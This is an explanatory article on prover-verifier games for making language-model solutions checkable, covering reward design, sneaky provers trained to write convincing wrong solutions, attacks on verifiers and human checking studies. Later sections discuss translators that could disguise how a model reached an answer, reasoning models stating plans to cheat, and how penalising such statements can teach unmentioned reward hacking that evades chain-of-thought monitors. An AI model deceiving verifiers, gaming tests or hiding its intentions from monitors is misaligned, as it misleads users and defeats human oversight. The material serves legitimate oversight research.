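Kirchner and colleagues train the prover with reinforcement learning, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model. The verifier's training method, direct gradient descent, would not work here because it requires calculating how a small change in the prover's output would affect the score. The prover writes by choosing one word or word fragment at a time, and these choices cannot be varied by small amounts. Kirchner and colleagues also subtract from the reward a small penalty that grows as the prover's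 output probabilities move away from those of its original version.

Both roles share one set of weights, so training in one role can affect the other. The helpful prover's accuracy rises for most of a round and then drops towards the end. Kirchner and colleagues tentatively attribute this drop to the shared weights, and Kim and Lee saw a similar drop in their reproduction.

In the main experiment, a round ends when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. According to OpenAI, training as a whole ends when the sneaky prover can no longer convince the verifier with incorrect solutions. Kim and Lee's reproduction reached this point in its fourth round, when the sneaky prover failed to match the helpful prover's scores in eight passes through the data.

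This stopping rule complicates comparisons between rounds. As verifiers become harder to fool, rounds last longer, so the helpful prover also gets more training. Because each prover starts afresh every round, an improvement in the helpful prover could come from a better verifier, extra training steps, or both. Kirchner and colleagues saw no qualitative difference when they fixed the number of steps, so extra training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

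### The signed reward

The reward that worked best is the signed relative convincingness reward. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions. Subtracting the batch's average score from each solution's score V gives a centred score, V′. The reward is then:

- V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution fits the role
- −V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution does not fit the role
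- −1, if V′ is zero or below

A correct solution fits the helpful role and an incorrect one fits the sneaky role. Suppose a batch has four solutions with raw scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1. Subtracting the average of 3 gives centred scores of +2, +1, −1 and −2. The table shows the reward each solution would get in each role.

| Solution | Centred score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
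|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Only one solution in each role earns a positive reward, so the helpful prover learns to write more like the convincing correct solution, and the sneaky prover more like the convincing wrong one. Rewards are relative to the prover's average score, so as that average rises, a solution must score higher to earn the same reward.

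Theorem 1 requires any solution that fits the role to earn more than any that does not. The rewards in the table break this condition, since in the helpful role the correct solution with a centred score of −1 earns no more than the wrong solution above it. A wrong solution with a centred score of +0.3 would even earn more in that role (−0.3) than a correct but unconvincing one (−1). The theorem also requires the more convincing of two fitting solutions to earn more, but this fails below the average, where every solution earns −1.

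Kirchner and colleagues accept these violations because they want to prioritize convincingness over fitting the role, and they found that this helped training converge. Under the signed reward, the label affects the reward only when a solution scores above average. This matters most for the sneaky role, because a prover could easily be wrong by writing nonsense, and the verifier would learn little from rejecting it. The signed reward gives unconvincing nonsense the same −1 as an unconvincing correct solution, so the sneaky prover gains nothing by writing it.

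The reward also penalises convincing mistakes more than obvious ones. In the helpful role, a wrong solution with a centred score of +2 earns −2, whereas a wrong solution that scores below average earns only −1. Kim and Lee's variant penalises both kinds of mistake equally. It gives −2 to every solution that does not fit the role and to every solution that scores below average, so a solution that does not fit can never earn more than one that does.

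### The gated reward and the two styles

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that follows the theorem more closely, the correctness-gated convincingness reward. A solution that fits its role earns its raw score V, and any other solution earns −2, which is lower than almost all the verifier's scores. If the example's raw scores were +2, +1, −1 and −2, the helpful role would earn +2, −2, −1 and −2. The unconvincing correct solution now earns more than the convincing wrong one, as the theorem requires. They also tested a third reward, which uses the verifier's score alone and has no roles.

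Training went worse with the gated reward. If verifiers are becoming more robust, the sneaky prover should need more steps to succeed in each round, but the number of steps fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise only from round 5. Within a round, the sneaky prover's accuracy dropped quickly, while its solutions became convincing more slowly than with the signed reward. The reason may be that, in the sneaky role, practically every wrong solution gets a higher reward than every correct one, so the prover can make its first gains just by getting answers wrong, regardless of style.

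Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles then settled into different styles and that the verifier learned to recognise them. Suppose the verifier's data contain 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions, and the helpful role wrote 45 of the correct ones and the sneaky role 45 of the incorrect ones. A verifier that recognises the helpful style and scores it highly will be right 90 times out of 100 without checking any arithmetic. This is the same weakness as the "tell" that worried Anil and colleagues. A later sneaky prover could exploit it by writing a wrong answer in the helpful style.

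To measure how different the roles had become, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to predict which role had written a solution. They trained a new classifier for every 400 steps of prover training, each on a small set with equal numbers of helpful and sneaky solutions. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen solution from one role above one randomly chosen from the other. A value of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the roles perfectly.

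| Reward | Early rounds | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | Rises close to 1 by the end of the first round | Stays close to 0.5 throughout the last round |
| Gated | High | Remains high |

With the signed reward, training progressed even though the styles diverged in the first round too. The two runs differ in whether that separation lasted. The classifier is so small that it can probably detect only surface features, such as phrasing or layout. By the last round with the signed reward, those features no longer revealed the role, so a verifier had to rely on something else.

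The measurements fit the explanation but do not establish it, because the rewards differ in several ways. Kirchner and colleagues present the link between separation and poor progress as a hypothesis. They tuned the mixture of earlier solutions for the signed reward and reused it for the gated one, and they say the gated reward may have needed other settings or more rounds. They did not ask people to judge the solutions it produced, so its effect on human readers is unknown. A more direct test would be to rewrite both roles' solutions in a common style before training the verifier. If the explanation is right, the gated reward should then work better.

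### Labels, finite answers and written reasons

No one has to rate the clarity of solutions or mark individual steps as right or wrong during this training. OpenAI presents this as a significant advantage because it makes the method less dependent on human judgements of legibility. The training does depend heavily on correctness labels. They determine which solution in a pair the verifier should prefer, how to balance the mixture of earlier solutions, and the sign of the prover's reward. The experimenters also need them to tell when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions have caught up.

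Kirchner and colleagues had labels for every training problem, but they say it would be more realistic for some answers to have no trusted label. They suggest that the verifier could then rely on other signals, such as whether repeated attempts agree. Liu and colleagues' findings on synthetic problems suggest a difficulty with using agreement, which was common mainly on easy problems.

Another option is to treat the assigned role as the label. *DUEL* (2026) does this with models that read both images and text. One copy of a model writes a true claim about an image and then a false one, and a second copy must answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. No person labels the claims, so the labels are correct only when the first model writes true and false claims as instructed. In grade-school mathematics, a helpful prover often gets the answer wrong despite its instructions, and a role-based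 label would mark those mistakes as correct. It would also directly reward the verifier for recognising which role had written a solution. Kirchner and colleagues blame this shortcut for the gated reward's poor results.

The method also needs answers that a program can compare with a key. Kirchner and colleagues describe it as fully general provided that the set of final answer labels is finite, and their formal set-up gives each problem one known answer. A math word problem is suitable because it ends in a number. A legal opinion or a research plan may be good or bad in many ways, so developers would have to reduce it to a verdict, such as whether a court upheld the opinion, before they could use it in training.

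Finally, the prover must be able to put the reasons for an answer into words. Kirchner and colleagues point out that people recognise faces easily but find it hard to explain why a face belongs to a particular person. They hope that a model trained on a varied set of labelled subjects would also write legibly in subjects where labels are scarce. They trained on only one dataset, with fairly easy problems and standardised solutions, and did not test whether legibility carries over to other subjects.

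## What the training did for small verifiers and for human checkers

With each round of training, the sneaky prover needed more training steps to write wrong solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. This may be because the verifiers became harder to fool, or because the two roles share weights and training the helpful role held the sneaky one back. Kirchner and colleagues therefore attacked the finished verifiers with separately trained provers that had only the sneaky role.

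### Attacks on the finished verifiers

The three attacks rewarded the attacker differently. The first used the signed reward, as in the game. The second used the gated reward, which these verifiers had not faced in training. These two attacks succeeded once 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones from the same round. The third used the verifier's score alone and succeeded if the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%, which would mean the attacker had found a way to score well without solving the problems.

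Kirchner and colleagues number the rounds from 0, when the verifier has seen only ordinary mistakes. They attacked verifiers of several sizes from five rounds, stopping each attack after 8,000 training steps. No attack succeeded after round 0 against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, but the signed and score-only attacks worked until round 4 against those with a thousandth. Attackers generally needed more steps against later verifiers and against larger ones.

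Verifiers of the same size differ from round to round only in their training mixture, so the improvement after round 0 most likely comes from the provers' solutions in that mixture. Tuning is an unlikely explanation, because Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mixture for the smaller of these two sizes, and the larger verifier did better with the same settings.

An attacker that fails within 8,000 steps might succeed with more, and Kirchner and colleagues interpret the results as an increase in the computation an attacker would need to find an exploit. Their attackers learned only from the verifier's scores. Someone with access to the verifier's weights could search more directly, as Anil and colleagues did when they adjusted messages number by number against a frozen verifier. Kirchner and colleagues say a more complete evaluation would include attacks of this kind.

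Kirchner and colleagues also tested the verifiers on the helpful prover's own mistakes, using best-of-n accuracy. The prover writes n solutions to a problem, the verifier picks the one it scores highest, and the accuracy is how often that solution is correct. A more accurate prover would raise this figure even if the verifier chose at random. To prevent this, they built each set from equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, drawing on up to 2,560 solutions per problem, so that a random choice would be right half the time for any n.

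Balanced best-of-n accuracy rose over the rounds. Each verifier judged solutions from the helpful prover of its own round, so the rise could reflect better verifiers, clearer solutions or both. The set of problems may also have changed, since a problem is included only if the prover has written at least n/2 correct and n/2 incorrect solutions to it. As the prover improves, fewer problems have enough incorrect solutions.

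### Verifiers that are too small or too large

Training went similarly for verifiers with about 1/1,000 to 1/60 of the prover's compute. It went wrong at the two sizes Kirchner and colleagues tried outside that range.

When the verifier had 1/10,000 of the prover's compute, training was unstable and produced weak provers that wrote poorly. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father opens with repeated promises to define some useful concepts and notations. It then switches from years to dollars, gives 3 times 5 as 190, adds this to 300 and arrives at 385. Presumably the verifier gave high scores to phrases that often appear in careful explanations. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model this limited may be unable to check solutions. If so, it cannot reward clear solutions, because it cannot tell whether they are right.

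With a verifier as large as the prover, the provers solved problems well but wrote illegible solutions, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, which would explain the lack of robustness. The illegible writing may have a different cause. The theory of the game suggests that a verifier that can follow an obscure solution would not necessarily score it below a clear one.

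Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that poorly chosen settings could also be responsible, since they tuned the mixture only for verifiers at 1/1,000. Kim and Lee, whose main verifier had 1.5 billion parameters, also briefly tried one with 0.5 billion and saw only limited improvement in legibility when they read the results.

A developer would probably have to find a suitable verifier size by trial and error, and might have to repeat the search for a stronger prover or a harder subject. Accuracy would be a poor guide, because the equal-sized verifier produced accurate provers and the problem became visible only when someone read their solutions.

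### Forty-five seconds per solution

For the main human study, Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 contractors to judge solutions to GSM8K test problems. The solutions came from the starting model, a model trained only for correctness, and the helpful prover at the end of each round. For each problem, the researchers took up to one correct and one incorrect solution from each model. They assigned solutions to contractors at random but gave everyone a balance of correct and incorrect ones from each model, so guessing would be right about half the time.

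The contractors had 45 seconds per solution. Kirchner and colleagues told them to judge the whole solution rather than just the answer, to use no scratch paper, calculator or internet, and to guess if time ran out. The contractors were paid for completing the work but got no feedback on their judgements, and each worked for at most four hours, to limit learning and fatigue. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four contractors whose results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. They report 15,983 judgements, or a little over 200 per person.

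In one sample task, a container holds a frog, a beetle, a toad, a snake and a bird. The solution works out each animal's weight, adds 20 pounds for the container and correctly reaches 260 pounds, but it also includes the words "the pink frog is a green toad". Contractors had instructions to be lenient about such slips and concentrate on the mathematics. A reader has 45 seconds to decide whether the slip is harmless and whether the seven or so calculations are right.

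The model trained only for correctness had no verifier, and its reward depended only on whether its final answer matched the key. As training went on, its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible, though they were often still correct. Contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones, but they were slower with the correctness-trained model's solutions and, according to OpenAI, made nearly twice as many errors. Checking matters most on problems that the model cannot reliably solve, and the contractors' accuracy fell most on those.

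The contractors checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from one round to the next. By the end of training, the prover's solutions were about as legible as the starting model's, and it solved considerably more problems. The starting model had already learned to write clearly from human-written mathematics, and the game kept or restored that clarity. The game therefore improved legibility compared with correctness-only training and with its own early rounds, but not compared with the model before reinforcement learning.

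The amount of training might explain part of the contrast. Kirchner and colleagues could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible, and they say they know of no principled way to choose a stopping point. But the amount of training cannot explain the trend within the game, where later rounds lasted longer and still produced solutions that were easier to check. The penalty for drifting from the original model cannot explain it either, because the penalty was equally small for every method.

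The choice of problems may also have affected the comparison. In each round, Kirchner and colleagues excluded the roughly one-third of problems on which the prover's 128 attempts were all correct or all incorrect. A stronger prover solves more of the easy problems on every attempt, so the problems left for contractors to judge are harder. This could explain some of the contractors' errors on the correctness-trained model's solutions. For the helpful prover, the same effect would have made the improvement that Kirchner and colleagues found smaller.

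The study has no comparison in which contractors see only the problem and the final answer, so it is hard to know how much of the contractors' accuracy came from reading the solution. Some adults can solve a grade-school word problem in their heads within 45 seconds, and could then judge the answer without following the written steps.

### Subtler errors and a flawed pilot

The main study covered only the helpful prover, so the incorrect solutions in it were accidental mistakes. The abstract also reports that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions during training. This comes from an earlier pilot in which 10 contractors had at most one minute per solution. The contractors judged the rounds in order from round 0 over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results. They mention this flaw in the main text and explain it in an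 appendix, but omit it from the abstract.

The order could have biased the result in either direction. Practice would have made the contractors better at catching errors in the later rounds, which would hide part of a real decline. Tiredness or boredom would have made them worse and could have produced a decline by itself. The contractors still labelled a comparatively high share of the sneaky solutions correctly. The pilot's accuracy figures are not directly comparable with the main study's, because the time limit and the group of contractors differed.

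Other evidence suggests that the errors became subtler. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of each sneaky solution. The lowest rating in a solution stayed very low across rounds, so GPT-4 could still detect a flaw. The average rating rose, which means that more of the text around the flaw was sound.

The paper's examples show that errors became subtler with training, though not in every case. A solution from round 0 adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. In a problem from round 3, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. This rounds up to four gallons instead of three, so each person pays $100 instead of $75. The rest of the solution is correct. Another round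 3 solution has more obvious errors, giving November 11 days and counting 14 days from the start of November to the end of February.

The verifiers' growing robustness is only partly reassuring for human oversight, because each new verifier trains on misleading solutions from earlier rounds and human readers do not. If the pilot's result is real, a solution that fools a late verifier is more likely to fool a person than one that fools an early verifier.

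### Whether a better deceiver is a cost or a tool

The training also produces a sneaky prover, which a developer may not want. In the main experiment it shares the helpful prover's weights, so anyone who deploys the helpful prover also deploys a model trained to write convincing wrong solutions. A suitable prompt might bring this behaviour back. Developers could avoid the problem by using separate networks for the two roles, as Kirchner and colleagues did when they trained sneaky-only attackers, but this would take more computation.

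Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the sneaky prover could also supply training material by inserting errors for a critic to find. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to single steps of a solution. It starts with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. One copy, the sneaky generator, turns a correct step into an incorrect one, and the other, the critic, judges whether steps are right. If the critic spots the error, it gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets −1; if it misses the error, the rewards are reversed.

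An answer key covers only final answers, so this design needs another way to tell whether an altered step is wrong. Chen and colleagues have another model finish the solution several times from each version of the step. They use the pair of steps only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step succeed and none from the altered step do. This excludes harmless changes of wording, but also any error that the other model can recover from.

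After two rounds of the game, the critic's accuracy had risen from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the errors, and from 71.0% to 75.8% on PRM800K, a similar set. The game therefore helped the critic find errors that the sneaky generator had not written, though some of the gain may have come from further training alone.

Chen and colleagues started with two players of equal size, which had caused trouble for Kirchner and colleagues. In Chen and colleagues' setup, the initial generator was weaker than the critic. They found that evenly matched games helped more, so they paired the updated generator with the original critic for the second round. The sneaky generator also has an easier job than a sneaky prover, because it alters one step instead of writing a whole misleading solution.

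A skilled deceiver is mainly an asset as long as the developer keeps it separate and never deploys it. Accuracy on labelled solutions doesn't show whether the critics it trains also help people notice subtle errors.

### From one small verifier to people

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that legibility to small models seemed to carry over to people. The training did not reward the prover for being clear to human readers. Over the training rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the contractors became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions.

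This is a correlation across the rounds of a single training run, in which the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's compute. In the attacks, a verifier ten times larger was more robust, but the main study did not test whether it also led to clearer writing for people. It might not, since a more capable verifier can follow solutions that a hurried person cannot.

The use of grade-school maths problems also favoured transfer from small verifiers to people. These problems have short, standardised solutions, and an error is usually a single miscalculation or misreading of the problem. A small model and a person can both find such errors by checking line by line. In a long proof or a large program, an error may depend on statements that are far apart, and the model and the person may fail in different ways. Kirchner and colleagues say they want to extend the method to harder mathematics,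 coding and less clear-cut tasks.

Because contractors were tested at only one time limit, 45 seconds per solution, the results don't show whether the game makes solutions easier to understand or mainly quicker to read. The correctness-trained model's solutions were both obscure and long, and either could make a solution hard to check in that time. With five minutes per solution, contractors might have coped with the length but not the obscurity. Testing several time limits would help distinguish the two effects.

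The models in the main experiment all came from the GPT-4 family, so the prover and verifier may have had similar writing habits. Kim and Lee used a verifier based on Qwen2 and a prover based on Llama 2. In their variant of the game, a model rewrites another model's solutions so that a verifier can check them. As in the original, the sneaky role needed more steps in the second round than in the first. The honest rewrites generally became shorter and more structured. These results suggest that the training dynamics do not depend on one company's models, but they are weaker evidence about legibility because Kim and Lee did not have people check the solutions.

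### How readable reasoning models are

Since 2024, developers have trained many reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer. The training mostly rewards correct final answers, much like the correctness-only training that made solutions unintelligible in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. Several researchers have measured how well people or weaker models can follow these traces.

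Early evidence of unintelligible reasoning traces turned out to be partly an artefact. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, often wrote gibberish when answering hard science questions. For *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code but had a different company host the model. The average illegibility score, as graded by GPT-4o, fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the share of traces scoring 7 or more fell from 20% to zero. The model also answered slightly more questions correctly. The first host had probably been running a damaged version of the model, and Jose agreed in a comment that the original results were contaminated.

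*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) also found readable traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated traces from five models on difficult questions that the models had answered correctly, and average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum. The scores are Gemini's estimate of whether a person could follow the text, and the rating instructions exclude the quality of the reasoning. One example in those instructions gets full marks even though it correctly finds a hypotenuse of 5, rejects that result by citing an invented "Newton's law of triangles", and then answers 5 anyway. Readers could therefore miss many errors in traces that score highly.

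In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), 100 people each rated one of four kinds of reasoning text on a five-point scale. DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 3.46 for how easily readers could follow each step, while summaries of the same traces scored 4.54. The raw traces also scored worst for mental effort and frustration. These ratings reflect readers' impressions, and a fluent summary could be pleasant to read without helping anyone find a mistake.

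Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell how a model uses its own reasoning trace. They removed single sentences from traces for GSM8K problems and recorded whether a later sentence changed when the model rewrote it. Eighty people then tried to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal had changed the later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one example, the later sentence states that each sprint is 60 metres. Removing a remark about breaking the problem down step by step changed that sentence, but removing the sentence that had already given the distance did not.

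This is consistent with the contractors' results, because a reader can verify that three sprints of 60 metres make 180 metres without knowing which sentence caused the model to write it. Levy and colleagues measured what Kirchner and colleagues call explainability, and their result shows that a legible text may reveal little about the process that produced it.

Evidence from weak models is closer to the prover-verifier setting. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models progressively longer openings of a stronger model's trace, had them finish the problem each time, and averaged their accuracy. A trace scores well on this measure if it spells out steps that a weaker model could not supply itself. Across more than 84,000 traces from 12 reasoning models, the more accurate models tended to score slightly worse, with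 a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, ranked eleventh, but Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first and was among the four most accurate, so a model can be both accurate and legible to weaker models.

In mathematics, the measure also predicted how well weak models could check traces. When a small model flagged a solution as wrong, the flag was more often correct if the trace came from a model that ranked high on the measure. On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues accounted for trace length. They suggest that checking those answers takes factual knowledge that small models lack and cannot work out from the text. Prover-verifier training may face the same limit, since clearer writing cannot help a verifier that lacks the knowledge to judge whether the stated facts are true.

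*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared people's judgements with and without the model's written justification, which the contractor study did not do. Nineteen students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 80.9% of the time when they saw the justification and 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer. Each student judged only eight answers of each kind, so the gap is about four judgements out of 152 and could easily be chance. The justifications gave these students no visible help, but the students had passed a mathematics test to take part and could often work out the answer themselves. People who cannot solve the problem might benefit more.

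For larger comparisons, Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters, which agreed moderately well with the students. Their measure gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a rater who accepts everything scores only 50%. It also gives equal weight to answers that are easy and hard to judge without a justification. Across seven models and five sets of questions, more accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because raters missed more of their wrong answers. Some of this may be because stronger models usually make their mistakes on harder questions, although the weighting partly corrects for difficulty.

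Zhu and colleagues also tested versions of one small model, Tulu 3.1, from successive stages of its training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Of the wrong answers that a rater had accepted without seeing a justification, raters who read the justification rejected 71.7% at an early stage of training and 60.2% after training on preferences between pairs of responses. Kirchner and colleagues used the same kind of problems, but Tulu's training did not include a verifier that learned from deliberately misleading solutions.

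## What legibility costs in accuracy, and separating solving from explaining

After training, the helpful prover was more accurate than the starting model and about as easy to check, but a model trained only for correctness solved more problems. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. Kim and Lee put it at about 20 percentage points, with the helpful prover at 60% accuracy and the correctness-trained model at 80%. According to OpenAI, the game produced half the improvement of correctness-only training, which would put the starting model at about 40%.

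The experiment may have inflated the legibility tax, because sharing weights with the sneaky role may have lowered the helpful prover's accuracy and the signed reward penalised correct solutions that scored below average. The tax also depends on when training stops, because the helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds and closed part of the gap.

### Working and explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a more basic cause was their use of a single text for two purposes. The prover wrote its steps both to reach an answer and to show a reader that the answer was right.

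Working that helps a model solve a problem can be a poor explanation of the answer. The correctness-trained model's solutions grew until they hit the maximum length, at which point its accuracy dropped sharply. It also solved problems in several ways, which can catch mistakes but gives a hurried reader more to check. A prover whose working also has to satisfy a small verifier may lose habits that helped it find the answer. Kirchner and colleagues therefore think they may have overestimated how much accuracy is lost by making solutions legible. They propose training one model to be as accurate as possible and a second to turn its working into a legible justification.

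Some commercial products already separate solving from explaining. Roytburg and colleagues excluded proprietary models from their comparison because the developers provide only summaries of the reasoning.

### A solver, a translator and a verifier

Kim and Lee implement the proposal. They first train a solver, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, on 8,000 grade-school problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then freeze its weights and collect 16 of its solutions to each problem.

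A second model, the translator, also starts from Llama 2 and plays two roles. In the faithful role, it reads the problem and the solver's solution and writes a clearer version that should end in the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. In the sneaky role, it also receives the correct answer and has to write a convincing solution that ends in a wrong one. It can reuse the solver's mistake, if there is one, or invent its own.

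The verifier reads the problem and the rewritten solution, but not the solver's original, and estimates whether the answer is right. Training alternates between the verifier and the translator for eight rounds, and both restart from their original weights each round. The translator trains until its sneaky rewrites score higher on average than its faithful rewrites of correct solutions, or until it has made eight passes through the data.

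To state what this game should achieve, let t be the faithful rewrite of the solver's solution to a problem, and u the sneaky one. As before, v is the verifier's score and c is the correctness label. Let f(t) be 1 if t ends in the solver's answer and 0 if it does not. Kim and Lee want three properties:

- Faithfulness: f(t) = 1 on every problem.
- Completeness: whenever c(t) = 1, v(t) = 1.
- Soundness: for every possible solution z with c(z) = 0, v(z) = 0.

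Completeness here no longer requires every answer to be correct, as it did in the original game, so accuracy depends entirely on the solver. A solver that was always wrong would still meet the condition if paired with a verifier that rejected everything.

The verifier's utility is the same as in the original game, with t and u in place of the helpful and sneaky solutions. The translator's utility is:

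Translator's utility = ½ E[r(v(t), f(t))] + ½ E[r(v(u), 1 − c(u))]

The reward r meets the same two conditions as in the original game, but a rewrite now fits the honest role if it agrees with the solver, whether or not the solver is correct.

Kim and Lee prove that, when the verifier moves first, the equilibria are exactly the cases in which all three properties hold. The proof is similar to the proof of Theorem 1 in the original game, with two additions. If the faithful translator changed the solver's answer, it could get a higher reward by restoring that answer, so it must be faithful at equilibrium. If the solver is wrong, both roles submit wrong solutions, and the verifier can avoid a loss only by scoring both 0. Like Theorem 1, this theorem places no limit on what the verifier can work out.

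The actual training uses a variant of the signed reward. The translator writes four versions at a time, and Kim and Lee rescale the verifier's scores so that each batch has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A version's reward is −2 if it does not fit its role or if its score is average or lower. Otherwise, its reward is its rescaled score, with the sign reversed if it is a faithful rewrite of a wrong answer. The table shows the rewards for one batch in which every version fits its role.

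| Rescaled score | Faithful role, solver right | Faithful role, solver wrong | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.4 | +1.4 | −1.4 | +1.4 |
| +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| −0.6 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The reversed sign departs from the theory, in which a faithful rewrite of a wrong answer earns more the more convincing it is. It discourages the translator from making wrong answers look highly convincing, but doesn't encourage it to expose them. In a batch of four, no rescaled score can reach 2, so a rewrite of a wrong answer that scores above average always earns more than one that scores below average.

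### What the accuracy figures measure

Kim and Lee tested their models on 1,024 problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before this training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Translation lost about one correct answer in 1,024, so the accuracy penalty for legibility has almost disappeared. The design nearly guarantees this result, because the faithful translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The translator did so on 99.8% of the test problems. Its accuracy would be the same if the text before the answer were nonsense.

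The tax is a trade-off between accuracy and legibility, so to remove it, the translations must also be as legible as solutions from the ordinary game. Kim and Lee ran no human study and support their claim of better legibility with sample outputs. They also don't report how often the final verifier accepted translations of the solver's roughly 440 wrong answers in the test. If it accepted many, the translator would be making wrong answers look correct.

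The comparison with the ordinary game is also hard to interpret. Kim and Lee's ordinary prover made only about a quarter of the solver's gain over the starting model, whereas OpenAI's made half, so something in the reproduction increased the legibility tax. Kim and Lee used different models and a different reinforcement learning algorithm, gave the sneaky prover the true answer, and stopped after four rounds.

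They also suggest that their prover may have lost accuracy because it could not reason before writing its proof. The translator can draw on up to 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments) of the solver's reasoning, but the ordinary prover has to solve the problem in the same text that the verifier reads. A fairer baseline would let that prover reason privately first. If this recovered most of the lost accuracy, developers could use a single model without a separate translator.

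### Explanations that match only the answer

In one of Kim and Lee's samples, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem is to find the total. The trained solver multiplies 42 by 3 to get 126, adds 42 and answers 168. The faithful translator's final version states that people borrowed 42 books yesterday and works out 126 for today, but then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition, even though the translator is instructed to make no logical leaps.

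The sneaky translator's final version has the same two steps and gives the answer as 126. Its mistake is leaving out the addition, but the faithful version leaves it out too, so a reader can no longer tell from the written steps which solution is right and has to go back to the question. Kim and Lee present the faithful version as an improvement because it is much shorter than the translator's first attempt, which repeated itself at length.

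Roytburg and colleagues found a similar problem with treating brevity as legibility. Among the 12 reasoning models they compared, Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest traces, averaging 686 tokens, but ranked seventh for how much its traces helped weaker models finish a problem. Magistral-Small, whose traces were among the next shortest, ranked last. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first with long and repetitive traces. A translator could fail in the same way if its verifier can fill in missing steps that a human reader cannot.

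A further limitation is that Kim and Lee call the translator's account "faithful" if it ends in the same answer as the solver's, whereas research on explanations usually reserves the word for accounts that reflect how the model reached its answer. Kim and Lee prompt the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does. If the solver guessed 168, or found it in a leaked answer key, the translator could supply a valid derivation and earn full reward.

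Whether this matters depends on what the reader wants from the explanation. Someone who only needs the number of books can check the derivation and ignore how the model reached the answer. But someone supervising a model that writes software may need to know whether it solved the task or found a way around the tests, and a translator that replaces the model's reasoning with a more respectable argument would hide the difference.

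*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) outlines a translator meant to recover the original reasoning of models that may have learned to reason in a code people cannot read. The translator starts as a copy of the reasoning model, so it may understand the code. The design also uses an earlier version of the model, from before it could have learned such a code. This version could test the translations, because one that enabled it to reach the same answer would have to state the necessary steps in ordinary language. Even then, a translator that can solve the problem itself might write new steps in place of the original ones.

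### Why the private reasoning might be left untrained

Separating working from explanation also lets developers train the explanation for clarity without putting the same pressure on the working. Kirchner and colleagues want this because training a chain of thought to score well with a verifier may make the model less accurate and may teach it to hide its intentions.

The second reason matters because reasoning models often write down what they are about to do. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that these models openly state plans to cheat on a task, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and that another language model can read the reasoning and flag those plans. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes such monitoring as potentially far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs.

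Penalising those statements can make them disappear without stopping the cheating. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes the tests 30% of the time, while a shortcut that exploits the tests always passes. Passing earns 1, and the developer subtracts 0.8 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. On average, the honest attempt earns 0.3, the openly discussed shortcut earns 0.2, and the unmentioned shortcut earns 1. Training will therefore favour taking the shortcut without mentioning it. A larger penalty would not help, because it would not apply to the unmentioned shortcut.

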